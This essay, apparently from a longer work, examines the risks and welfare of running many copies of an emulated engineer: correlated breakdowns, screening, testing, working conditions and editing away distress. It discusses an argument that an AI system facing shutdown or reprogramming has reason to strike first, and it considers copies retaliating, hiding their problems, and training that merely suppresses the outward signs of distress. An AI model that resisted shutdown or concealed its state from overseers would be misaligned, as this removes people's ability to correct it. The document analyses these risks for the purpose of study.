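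Hanson comes closer to making the claim when he warns that tightly controlled digital minds might revolt. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop a more general version of this warning. They argue that an AI system with its own goals has little to gain from peace with people who are free to switch it off or reprogram it whenever they like. It therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. They propose changing these incentives by giving such systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue.

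Their argument is strategic and applies whether or not anybody suffers. A comfortable engineer whom the company could delete at will would have the same reason to strike first as a miserable one, so better living conditions would not reduce this danger. The argument also covers only what the engineer has reason to do, and people often have reasons to retaliate that they do not act on. She might decide that the residents' safety mattered more than her own.

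Emma's treatment has a more practical drawback, which follows from the research on pay cuts. Greenberg notes that an explanation helps only if employees perceive it as honest and not manipulative. An emulation who discovers that her last three emergencies and her brother's funeral were tests has little reason to believe the company when it truthfully tells her that it had no choice about something. By testing her this way, the company may lose the trust it would need to calm a real grievance.

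### A thousand copies with one weakness

An employer of a thousand ordinary engineers expects a few of them to be unwell at any time and plans for it. With a thousand copies of one emulation, the same average rate of breakdown can carry a very different risk. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down during an afternoon. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten copies will break down in a typical afternoon. At the other extreme, all the copies share a weakness, and there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it and they all break down together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

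| | Independent breakdowns | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that break down | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none does | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all do | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that at least two out of three reviewers do | 0.03% | 1% |

The last row matters if the company guards against mistakes by having three copies vote on every change. If breakdowns are independent, the probability that two or more copies fail at once is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so voting cuts the chance of a bad decision by a factor of more than 30. If the breakdowns share a trigger, voting doesn't help, because all three copies fail together. Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

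Real copies would probably fall between the two extremes. They start with the same brain and memories, but each reviews different code and talks to different people, and small differences can build up over an afternoon. If only a tenth of the risk came from shared triggers, all thousand copies would break down together on about one afternoon in 1,000. The chance of this happening at least once in 250 working days would be about 22 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if all the risk came from shared triggers.

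How widely the copies share distress depends on its cause. A panic that begins with something in one engineer's code may affect only her. A grievance is more likely to be shared by all the copies, because it usually starts with something the company has done, and the manager tells every copy the same news at noon. A grievance could also spread from one copy to another. At the retailer studied by Coviello and colleagues, workers who had not run up refunds at first were more likely to start if many of their teammates had, though they were no more likely to resign when teammates did.

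If ten of a thousand copied engineers became deluded, they would stand out because the other 990 would disagree with them. If all thousand had the same grudge, their reviews would agree with one another, and only a human could notice anything wrong. Shulman saw that testing one copy can reveal the trigger for all of them, but if nobody has found a trigger, a good record is poor evidence that none exists. Suppose each copy had an independent 1 per cent risk of breaking down each afternoon. Fifty flawless afternoons would practically rule out that risk, since about 500 breakdowns would be expected by then. If a shared trigger had the same 1 per cent chance of occurring each afternoon, the chance of fifty flawless afternoons would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

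## Selection, testing and living conditions as remedies

A thousand copies share whatever weaknesses their original had, so it is cheapest to deal with a weakness before the scan. The company could look for a steadier engineer to copy. After the scan, it could test the emulation before giving her any responsibility, and give her a less stressful life. These remedies don't alter her mind, so they preserve the motives that made the company want to copy her. But they take money and time, and a company with competitors will want to save both.

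### Whom to copy

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Yana Feygin, Kelly Morris and Roman Yampolskiy propose a long search for the first person to upload. They would consider only volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for violent crime, or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. They would also exclude the researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. After an open call, applicants would take personality tests that were deliberately a bit long and tedious, so that the half-hearted dropped out. The finalists would then live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could observe their daily behavior and the finalists would have time to change their minds.

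The ideal candidate, described as friendly, compassionate, averse to conflict and contented over many years, suits the engineer's job less well than that description suggests. Feygin and her co-authors favour people who value stimulation and independence, because research links those values to happiness. Someone like that might thrive in an ordinary life but be wretched after two subjective years of reviewing code in one virtual office. A reviewer who dislikes conflict might also approve a doubtful change to avoid an argument. The studies of isolation suggest looking instead for somebody who has already lived through something similar, such as an Antarctic winter, and enjoyed it.

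### What screening catches and misses

Feygin and her co-authors take NASA's first astronauts as one of their models, but they give no evidence that astronaut selection predicts who will break down. Such evidence is hard to get, because space agencies do not fly the people they reject. Breakdowns in space have been rare, but there have been too few astronauts for this to show much. NASA's selectors did not foresee how Lisa Nowak, whom they chose in 1996, would behave a decade later. She flew on the space shuttle in 2006, and seven months later police in Florida arrested her for attacking a romantic rival.

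*Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) reviews research on submarine crews. In one comparison, submariners had twice the rate of psychiatric illness of sailors on surface ships between 1968 and 1973, although both groups had passed the same health screening. The navy did not assign sailors at random, so some of the difference may be due to who served where, but the screening evidently protected submariners much less than surface sailors. On two-month patrols, up to 5 per cent of a submarine crew needed treatment for problems ranging from minor anxiety to acute psychosis.

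Abrams also quotes a 1963 remark that the navy's most potentially dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of disturbance when they were first assigned. This is weaker evidence against screening than it seems. If the navy turned away most of the men who did show signs, most of those who later caused trouble would come from the rest, however good the screening was.

The best figures on screening come from the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the US military vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the number of people removed each year from 1975 to 1990 after passing the screening at entry. In 1975 the military removed 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3 per cent. The rate peaked at 5.0 per cent in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9 per cent by 1990, when the military removed 1,900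 of 66,510.

Many of these removals are irrelevant to emulations. Drugs accounted for 30 per cent of them over the whole period and alcohol for 11 per cent, and Abrams attributes most of the decline to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. About a quarter were for psychiatric or behavioural problems, or roughly 8 to 10 people per 1,000 each year. Even this figure doesn't measure how often people broke down, because an officer might remove a healthy man for odd behaviour and keep a disturbed one whom nobody had reported.

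Such a programme can miss serious problems, as it did at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state, which had 1,024 certified staff. In January 1989, an 18-year-old marine shot himself in a guard tower. That July, a missile technician suffocated an elderly couple in their home. The following January, another technician shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, and then killed himself. Recent reviews had found no problem with any of the three. Yet the marine had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, and the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. These warning signs did not reach anyone who could act on them.

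Repeated checks help with people who change after they are hired. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* describes a similar programme for the department's own staff. New entrants take a psychological test and have an interview. They are interviewed again at each recertification and tested again at least every third year. For an emulated engineer running at 1,000 times human speed, three years pass in about 26 hours. The Defense Department also allows for judgement by people who know the person. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) lists the certifying official's loss of confidence in someone's reliability as one of the grounds for mandatory removal.

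Screening also works differently when the employer copies whoever passes. Suppose one candidate in 100 would break down in the job, and the selectors catch 80 per cent of those while wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of the others. About one in 450 of the people who pass would still break down. In a workforce the size of the 1990 nuclear force, that would mean around 150 vulnerable people among 66,000 sound ones. If a company instead made a thousand engineers by copying one person who passed, there would be about a 1 in 450 chance that all of them were vulnerable, and otherwise none would be. But the company needs only one person, so it can reject almost every candidate, which no army could do.

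Copying several different people reduces the remaining risk. When Abrams wrote in 1986, launching an American land-based missile took four officers in two separate control centres. Similarly, if the three reviewers who vote on each change to the grid are copies of three different people, a hidden weakness in one person affects only one vote and cannot decide the result by itself. Feygin and her co-authors also want to upload several people from different cultures, partly so that they can support each other.

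Careful selection should survive commercial pressure fairly well, because the company pays for it once and every copy benefits. The pressure is more likely to affect the selection criteria. A company may prefer the fastest reviewer to the calmest, and it has little reason to pay to scan a second and third person who do the job less well. It will also find it hard to admit a mistake. In 1969 an air force major kept three guards in nuclear weapons security although he knew they had dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. A company that had spent billions of dollars on scanning one engineer, and destroyed her brain in the process, would have more reason than the major to ignore signs of instability.

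### What a clean test record proves

The company could put its emulated engineer through the same afternoon 3,000 times, which no employer can do with a human recruit. If her chance of breaking down in any one trial is p, the chance of n trials without a breakdown is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 3,000 trials without a breakdown, the company could be 95 per cent confident that her breakdown rate was below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

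A rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. A company that runs 1,000 copies on 250 afternoons a year would have up to 250 breakdowns a year. To be confident of no more than one a year on average, it would need 750,000 trials without a breakdown, which is as many afternoons as the copies would work in three years.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent. If the company runs 1,000 copies on each of three afternoons and tells them all the same news, it has tested 3,000 copies but only three announcements. Three afternoons without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only those shared triggers that would occur on more than 63 per cent of afternoons. The company should vary the news, the manager and the faults in the code, since this might reveal a trigger. But each set of conditions would then get fewer trials, and the record would still not cover conditions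 that nobody had thought to try.

Problems that take a long time to develop need long tests:

| What the company wants to know | Subjective length of one run | Clock time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she can get through an afternoon | 5 hours | 18 seconds |
| Whether she can get through a year | 1 year | Almost 9 hours |
| How she is in her fiftieth year | 50 years | 18 days |
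| How she is after three centuries | 300 years | 110 days |

Nobody knows of a shortcut to long test runs. A mind that will fail in its fiftieth year may seem well in its tenth, and no one has seen enough minds of this kind to recognise early signs of failure. A run of fifty subjective years would take only eighteen days, but a single clean run proves very little. By the same 95 per cent standard, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 clean runs, or 150,000 subjective years. At the LessWrong memo's estimate of running costs, even one run would cost roughly $9 billion to $35 billion, so this kind of testing would have to wait for much cheaper computers.

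Speeding up the test also works only if everything that matters to the engineer can speed up with her. If she is going to work at human speed among human colleagues, testing her through fifty years of working with them takes fifty years. The company could simulate the colleagues, but it would then be testing how she gets on with simulations. However, an engineer in this position lives much as people do, which makes her original's record a better guide to her, so the limit on testing matters less.

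An easier way to deal with the fiftieth year is to retire the emulated engineer long before she reaches it. If the company has many test runs of two subjective years without problems, it could retire every copy after eighteen months. The engineers would stay within the range that the tests covered, but the company would lose their experience just as they became most useful.

### Testing to breaking point

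If the engineer gets through every trial, the company learns that she can bear that much strain, but not where her limit is. To find it, the company would have to keep increasing the strain until she broke down, as OpenMind does with Emma, and so cause the harm it hoped to prevent. It might think this acceptable if she volunteered. Anders Sandberg discusses such a case in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, where an emulation agrees to very painful or even lethal experiments on the understanding that the copy who suffers will be deleted and replaced from a backup. He leaves open whether this would be moral, noting that present attitudes to self-experimentation forbid it but that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before.

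The copy in the experiment would remember volunteering but might change her mind once it began. If the testers let her stop, they would learn when she asks to stop, which is useful, but not her breaking point. If they refused, her earlier consent would do little to justify continuing.

The testers would also have to look after any emulation that broke down during testing. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, reasons that if it would be wrong to let a human in some condition die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his worry that developers could end up with many emulation "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. He meant flawed emulations, such as an early scan might produce, but the argument applies equally to emulations driven mad by a test. If 1 per cent of 3,000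 trials ended in breakdown, the company would have 30 patients to look after.

Sandberg is unsure whether researchers could store such patients while working on a better version. In the talk that Gizmodo covered, he said that some emulations might have rights but live lives not worth experiencing, or might be unable to express their wishes. Storage costs almost nothing compared with care, so a company under financial pressure would probably store its patients and put off deciding what to do with them.

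A gentler method is to raise the strain in small steps and stop at the first sign of trouble, as doctors do when they test the dose of a new drug. This could show that the engineer stays healthy under more strain than the job involves, though it would not find her breaking point. The testers also do not have to deceive her. The mock prisoner-of-war camp badly affected soldiers even though they knew it was an exercise. Hospitals and airlines tell their staff to expect drills, and the company could do the same.

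Commercial pressure is a greater threat to testing than to selection. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would take far more computing power to develop than to run, so companies could profit by selling their services in bulk soon after finishing them. Every week of testing would delay that income and help competitors. Companies would probably still run quick tests, which are cheap and useful for marketing, but long tests and tests under unusual conditions would be easier to drop.

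Checks can also become a formality, even where nobody makes a profit. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) concluded that the Personnel Reliability Program had become a "burdensome, largely administrative exercise" that detracted from the mission. It found that inspections, too, had come to replace the work they were supposed to improve. Yet the programme took only about three hours per person. *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that it took nearly 38,000 hours at air force bases in 2012 and covered 12,000 airmen.

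### Conditions that pay for themselves and conditions that don't

The engineer would need colleagues at her own speed, a body with working organs, rest, honest information and some way to complain or stop. A company that wanted its software reviewed well might provide several of these even if it didn't care about her. In his 1986 paper, Abrams calls team cohesion probably the most important influence on how well people do such jobs. He also reports that people perform best under low to moderate stress and poorly when work is dull, and he recommends rotating tasks.

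An emulation never needs to work at night, and in this respect could be better off than any human worker. Whenever a power grid failed, its operator could start a copy for whom it was ten in the morning. American submarine crews, by contrast, lived on an 18-hour cycle, with six hours on duty and twelve off, to which the human body clock cannot adjust. Many slept badly and became emotionally disturbed, and between a third and a half of a crew did not return for a second voyage. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began at 4 a.m., with a crew who had just gone on the night shift.

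Sandberg warned that virtual worlds like the online game Second Life might be too boring to live in. A better world would be mostly a one-off expense, which the company could spread over all the copies. Giving the engineer honest information also costs the company little, especially if it does so before saving the engineer's state.

Slowing the engineer to her family's pace is more expensive, because it gives up the speed that made her valuable. Answering her complaints is also more expensive. A thousand engineers running at 1,000 times human speed live through a million subjective hours every hour. If each complained once per subjective year, the company would receive about 114 complaints an hour. Only other emulations could reply quickly enough, and they might work for the same employer and share the same grievances.

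A right to stop work is the hardest to protect. Copies in the same situation will tend to make the same decision, so the company might lose all its reviewers at once, which would be much more disruptive than one human engineer walking out. The company would be most tempted to refuse when conditions were bad enough to make every copy want to leave. The right would also be worthless if stopping led to deletion, so the company would have to offer something better, such as rest followed by different work.

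The company might prefer to restore an earlier saved state. Sandberg calls this a "partial death", in which an emulation loses only the memories since her last backup. Restoring an engineer would remove the despair she built up over 200 days alone, but she would probably despair again after another 200 days alone. Restoring her makes more sense if the company also changes whatever was wrong. Even then, she would have a new grievance if she saw from the calendar that 200 days of her life were missing and nobody had asked her permission.

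### Who would make the company keep its promises

The people who provide all these conditions could withdraw them at any moment. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, answers that emulated people should have strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help keep others out.

An engineer whom nobody could secretly edit or erase would have less to fear and less reason to hide her troubles. But if nobody could look inside her computer or switch it off, nobody could easily stop her if she became psychotic. The company could avoid much of this problem by keeping the power to cut her connection to the grid at any time while giving up the power to delete or alter her. A hospital can similarly bar a surgeon from the operating theatre but not from her own home. The engineer might still hide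 an illness to keep her job, as many pilots do, but admitting it would no longer put her life at risk.

Chomanski doubts that legal protections would be enough, because imperfect people would have to enforce them. He imagines that a genie offers a man the chance to let a frozen embryo grow up. The child would have a device in its body that lets only this man change its moods and intelligence, or kill it. It would be permissible for him to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The real world is somewhere in between, so the answer depends on what stops him from abusing his power. Chomanski thinks that whether someone may create an emulation depends on the same thing.

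He then looks at how well existing institutions protect vulnerable people. Interest groups could capture a system of licences for creating emulations. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. There is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Citizens could in principle challenge bad policies, but most voters know little about politics and might not care about emulations.

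Chomanski therefore prefers competition to a single protector. He argues that people are less vulnerable if they can get what they need from several independent suppliers. Emulations who earned money could pay agencies to protect them, and change agencies if the service was poor. Because each mistreated emulation would be a potential customer, rival agencies would look for them, perhaps by monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

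The freedom to leave would help with safety as well as welfare, because workers who can leave have less need to retaliate. The company would still have to revoke an engineer's access to the grid as she left. But Chomanski's comparison is uneven, because he judges central institutions by their record and competing ones by a sketch that he admits lacks many details. An emulation can change agencies only if whoever controls her computer lets her contact other agencies and lets them inspect the computer. A law guaranteeing this would need the kind of enforcement he distrusts. A copy with five hours to live has no time to compare agencies. If competition between copies drives wages down to the cost of hardware, as Shulman expects, the engineer will have no money left to pay an agency.

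Competition could also weaken protection directly. Chomanski concedes in a footnote that governments might start a "race to the bottom", each narrowing its definition of abuse to attract emulation research, and he is not sure how to prevent it. He suggests in another footnote that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could sign contracts with protection agencies before their scans. A candidate would have the most bargaining power at that point, because she could still refuse to be scanned, but the company could also scan someone else who might ask for less.

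## Whether the capacity to suffer could be reduced without losing trusted motives

The company could also alter the engineer's emulated mind directly, whereas selection, testing and good living conditions leave it as it was copied. If the company knew which parameters of her model governed fear and despair, it could adjust them in the saved state to weaken both emotions, and every copy would start work with a milder temperament. Nobody understands the brain well enough to do this yet.

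Unless the company dampens the emulation's capacity for distress, she remains prone to the errors, retaliation and concealment that distress can cause. But if the company does dampen it, she is no longer the known person whose motives earned the trust.

The second half of the dilemma contains two claims. The first is that people care about others partly because they can suffer themselves, so an engineer who suffered less would care less. The second is that even if she cared as much as ever, the evidence from her original's record would describe somebody with a different temperament. Researchers can already test the first claim by analogy, because injuries, genes and drugs all change how people feel.

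### Brain damage and psychopathy

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, helps bring emotion into decisions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues put moral dilemmas to six people with damage to this region, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 people with none. The groups gave similar answers to most of the dilemmas. But the six people with ventromedial damage were much more willing to harm one person to save several in the hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding with it.

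*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a paper on people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, offers a likely reason. It notes that such patients show less bodily arousal when they face these dilemmas, so the thought of hurting someone probably upsets them less. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were more aroused than other people and more often refused to harm even one person.

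Operators of an overloaded grid sometimes have to cut off one district to save the rest. An engineer with a weaker aversion to harm might approve software that did this too readily, while one with a stronger aversion might hold out for a gentler option until the whole city lost power. In either case, the engineer's judgement would no longer be the one people trusted.

But the patients' injuries seem to have weakened guilt and sympathy while leaving anger intact, rather than simply removing the capacity to suffer. In another experiment from 2007, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that people with the same kind of damage rejected more unfair offers of money, even though refusing left them with nothing. An edit with the same effects would be close to the worst a company could make, but these patients provide little evidence about an edit aimed only at fear or despair.

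Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and manipulation, gives a more familiar reason to think that conscience needs distress. Psychologists have long associated it with low fear. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues measured how much 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners sweated while looking at pictures. The psychopaths responded less to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening ones. A 2016 meta-analysis by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues found that psychopathic people are worse at detecting and responding to threats, but found no good evidence that they feel less fear. They most clearly lack a normal response to other people's suffering, and may be capable of suffering themselves.

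Blair explains this by proposing that children who aren't upset by other people's tears never learn to stop hurting people. If so, distress may matter more for acquiring a conscience than for keeping one, and the engineer would already have had hers when the company scanned her. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported some support for this from two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to lie and steal without remorse, and reasoned poorly about moral problems. People who suffer similar injuries as adults usually still know right from wrong, although many behave irresponsibly anyway. So after an edit, the engineer would probably remember what she owed the residents, but the company would have to check that she still acted on it.

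### Painkillers and other people's pain

If people use some of the same mental processes to feel pain and to sympathise with others in pain, a painkiller should dull both. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, then listened to blasts of noise. Those on the painkiller found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother another student less, and felt less concern for that student.

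Psychologists at the University of Vienna got similar results with a sham painkiller, and then tested whether it also made people less helpful. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave the sham pill to 45 volunteers and compared them with 45 who took nothing. Each volunteer could squeeze a handgrip to spare a stranger between one and five electric shocks. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks. The sham pill made volunteers less willing to help, but only when they could spare the stranger a single shock. Those who took it also squeezed very slightly less hard. Unlike in the earlier studies, the pill reduced the volunteers' own pain without significantly changing how they rated the stranger's.

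In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) note that the placebo studies all come from their own Vienna laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. They gave 35 people naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural opioids, and expected both pain and empathy to increase. Instead, the volunteers felt less pain and were less bothered by watching someone else receive shocks. Both responses still changed in the same direction, which fits with a shared mechanism.

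Everyday use of painkillers shows little sign of reducing empathy or helpfulness. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 940 people for *A pill as a quick solution* and found no association between how often people took painkillers and how empathetic or helpful they said they were. People more inclined to take a pill reported slightly less concern for others (correlation −0.12). Garrison, McDonald and colleagues found in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing* that a standard dose of acetaminophen did not reliably alter the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures.

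Dulling pain may therefore make people slightly less responsive to other people's pain, but the effect is small and hard to reproduce. In the handgrip experiment, the effect disappeared when the volunteers could do more good. This is mildly reassuring when an engineer can prevent a blackout, but less so when she is deciding whether to spend an hour on a trivial fault.

Being upset by someone's pain is also different from caring about them. Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues (2019), in *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses*, tested 29 depressed patients before and after three months on antidepressants. Afterwards, videos of people in pain upset the patients less, but the patients judged that pain to be just as bad as before, felt electric shocks just as strongly, and reported just as much concern for others on a questionnaire.

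One experiment suggests that concern is more useful than discomfort. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had women watch someone called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. They had told some of the women that Elaine shared their values, to increase their concern for her. Among women who were free to leave, 91 per cent of those who had heard this offered to take the shocks, compared with 18 per cent of those who thought Elaine was unlike them. When leaving was difficult, the figures were 82 and 64 per cent. The percentages are rough because there were only 11 women in each group, but it seems that many women who were merely upset helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching. The engineer never sees the residents and can always ignore them, so the company should worry more about losing her concern than her discomfort.

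### A woman who feels almost no pain

Some people manage with very little distress. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman whom newspapers later identified as Jo Cameron. At 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She is missing a stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene and carries a common variant that weakens the gene. The gene's enzyme normally breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than other people's.

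Habib and colleagues found her talkative, happy and optimistic, but they did not test her empathy or examine how she treated people. Her case is therefore a reason only to doubt that a pleasant, functioning adult must be able to suffer much. A 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues is more direct. It found that 12 people born unable to feel pain recognised pain in faces about as well as anyone else. They tended to underestimate the pain of injuries when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction, especially if they were not very empathetic. An engineer without distress might similarly underestimate how much a power cut harms people she cannot see.

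Cameron also has problems that would matter in a control room. She often noticed burns only when she smelled her flesh burning, and she forgets words mid-sentence. Mice and rats with similar changes in body chemistry also have memory problems, so her forgetfulness may have the same cause as her calm.

A company could avoid the dilemma by copying someone like her. Her record would belong to a mind that already suffered very little, so nobody would have to edit that mind. Habib and colleagues think other people probably have the condition without being diagnosed. The company would need to find one who is also an excellent engineer and doesn't lose their train of thought.

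### Serotonin and the treatment of depression

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. The drug made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and they rejected fewer unfair offers of money. So a drug that doctors use to relieve distress made people more averse to harming others and less inclined to retaliate.

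This is weaker evidence for a harmless edit than it first appears, because the volunteers were not suffering less. In a later experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), people could give up money to prevent electric shocks. On a placebo, they gave up about 35 pence per shock to protect themselves and 44 pence to protect a stranger. Citalopram raised these amounts to about 60 and 73 pence. It made people more averse to both their own pain and other people's, as one would expect if the two are linked. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, lowered the amount for the stranger to about 35 pence and left the amount for themselves unchanged. Concern for others can apparently change separately from concern for oneself, but levodopa reduced concern for others, which a harmless edit would have to preserve.

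A single dose can also have different effects from long-term treatment. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that one dose of such a drug can paradoxically lower serotonin in some parts of the brain. Patients who take antidepressants for months are better evidence of what a lasting edit might do. Their families usually still recognise them as the same person. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* reports that treatment changed personality traits by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, mostly by making people more emotionally stable. That change would move an average person to about the 64th percentile. In a trial described in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, patients on the antidepressant escitalopram also became less disagreeable and less impulsive.

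Some of this change seems to come from the drug, not just from recovery. According to NIMH's *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*, patients on paroxetine changed much more than patients on a placebo whose depression had improved equally. But the engineer would be healthy when the company edited her, and the results for healthy people are less clear. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, a trial in healthy relatives of depressed patients, found no major direct effect on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions.

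The main risk identified in this research is emotional blunting, in which patients feel less of everything. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a 2026 review, gives estimates ranging from about 40 to over 60 per cent of patients, but most come from surveys that people with blunting may have been more likely to answer. Depression can also blunt feelings without any drug. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs* describes interviews with 38 patients, some of whom said that "just not caring" about things that used to matter had got them into trouble with money or work. An engineer in this condition would be calm and polite but careless. In one study of 316 patients, 35 per cent stopped treatment because of blunting. An emulation would need the company's permission to stop, and blunting might leave her too indifferent to ask for it.

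Treatment also differs from the proposed edit in its starting point. A depressed patient has usually moved away from her normal self, and successful treatment brings her back towards it. If the emulated engineer became depressed, treating her would make her original's record a better guide to how she will behave. Dampening the distress of a healthy engineer would make that record a worse guide, even if the change were the same size.

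### Three different edits

How much the company would lose depends on which edit it made. It could make her distress less intense, make it pass sooner, or remove it altogether:

| Edit | What she would probably lose | How far the original's record still counts | New testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less intense distress | Some urgency, and perhaps a little sympathy | Largely, if the reduction is small, since the original had calmer and tenser periods | Edited and unedited copies review the same software and face the same hard choices |
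| Shorter distress | Lingering guilt, worry and grievance | Well for her first reactions, poorly for what she does a week later | Runs of several months with repeated setbacks and unfinished problems |
| No distress | Fear, guilt and the sense that something is wrong | For her knowledge and skills, but hardly at all for her conduct under pressure | Almost as much as for a stranger |

The company has an advantage over doctors in testing the mildest edit, because it can start an edited and an unedited copy from the same saved state, give them the same work and compare their decisions. It should always compare against the unedited engineer, not the previous edited version. If the company reduced her distress by 5 per cent at a time, each version might be hard to tell from the last, but after 14 rounds her distress would be about half as intense as at the start (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). The comparison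 raises a moral problem, because the unedited copy must go through the full distress that the edit was meant to reduce.

Shortening distress works better than weakening it if the danger is misery that builds up. Suppose each setback adds distress D to an emulated engineer, which then fades by a factor of e^(−t/τ) after t days, where τ is her recovery time. If she has one setback a day, her distress just after each one eventually settles at D/(1 − e^(−1/τ)). With a recovery time of ten days, that is about 10.5D. Halving the intensity of each reaction lowers it to about 5.3D. Cutting the recovery time to two days instead lowers it to about 2.5D, and she still reacts to each new setback at full strength. Her reactions would have to be weakened to about a quarter of their strength to achieve the same reduction. Real moods are less regular, but the model shows why she could still feel alarm at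 a dangerous fault without accumulating months of despair.

The drawback of shortening distress is that some of it ought to last. An engineer who missed a fault on Monday may check similar code more carefully on Friday because she still feels bad about it. Shortening her resentment could also make her drop a justified complaint before anyone had addressed it. Quick recovery would not help with panic in the first few minutes, or with a copy who has only five hours to live.

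Removing distress altogether is a far greater change, and surgeons have attempted something like it. In the mid-twentieth century, they lobotomized tens of thousands of people with severe mental illness, and sometimes people in constant pain, by cutting connections to the front of the brain. Some patients with pain said they still felt it but no longer minded. Many lobotomy patients also lost their initiative, their tact and their interest in other people. Lobotomy was a crude operation, and an edit to software could be far more precise, so it might avoid these losses.

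Even a precise edit would have to replace distress with something that served the same function. In the 1970s the surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a substitute for pain for people who could not feel injuries because of leprosy. Sensors in their gloves and shoes warned them of dangerous pressure. Patients ignored the lights and sounds, and when Brand's team used electric shocks instead, some switched the system off whenever they wanted to do something risky. If the company gave the engineer a painless warning that she was overworked, it would have to ensure that the warning made her stop. A warning that strong might be distress again, at least in its effects on her behaviour.

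### Removing the signs of suffering

Bradley and Saad raise a similar difficulty about their fictional emulation, Emma. Developing her with a disabled "pain center" might make her less able to suffer, but they think it would probably also impair her ability to function, which would be bad for her and for anyone who hoped to benefit from her work. They compare this to the difficulty of changing a language model's behavior in only one narrow area. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning users, and it also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Brains differ from language models, but their parts are at least as interdependent.

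Emma's makers could instead monitor her brain and keep her out of any state associated with suffering in humans. Bradley and Saad point out that she spends much of her training in states outside the normal human range, where nobody would know what signs of suffering to look for. An accurate copy of one person would be easier to monitor, at least until the company began to edit the copy.

They also point out that the makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, not the suffering itself. Customers and regulators would see what an emulation said and how she looked. If an automated process adjusted the engineer until she stopped complaining, it could succeed by making her content or by making her unable or unwilling to complain. The second might well be easier, because speech and facial expression are a small part of what a brain does. The engineer would then be as fragile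 as before, but nobody could see her distress, which is worse for safety than leaving her alone.

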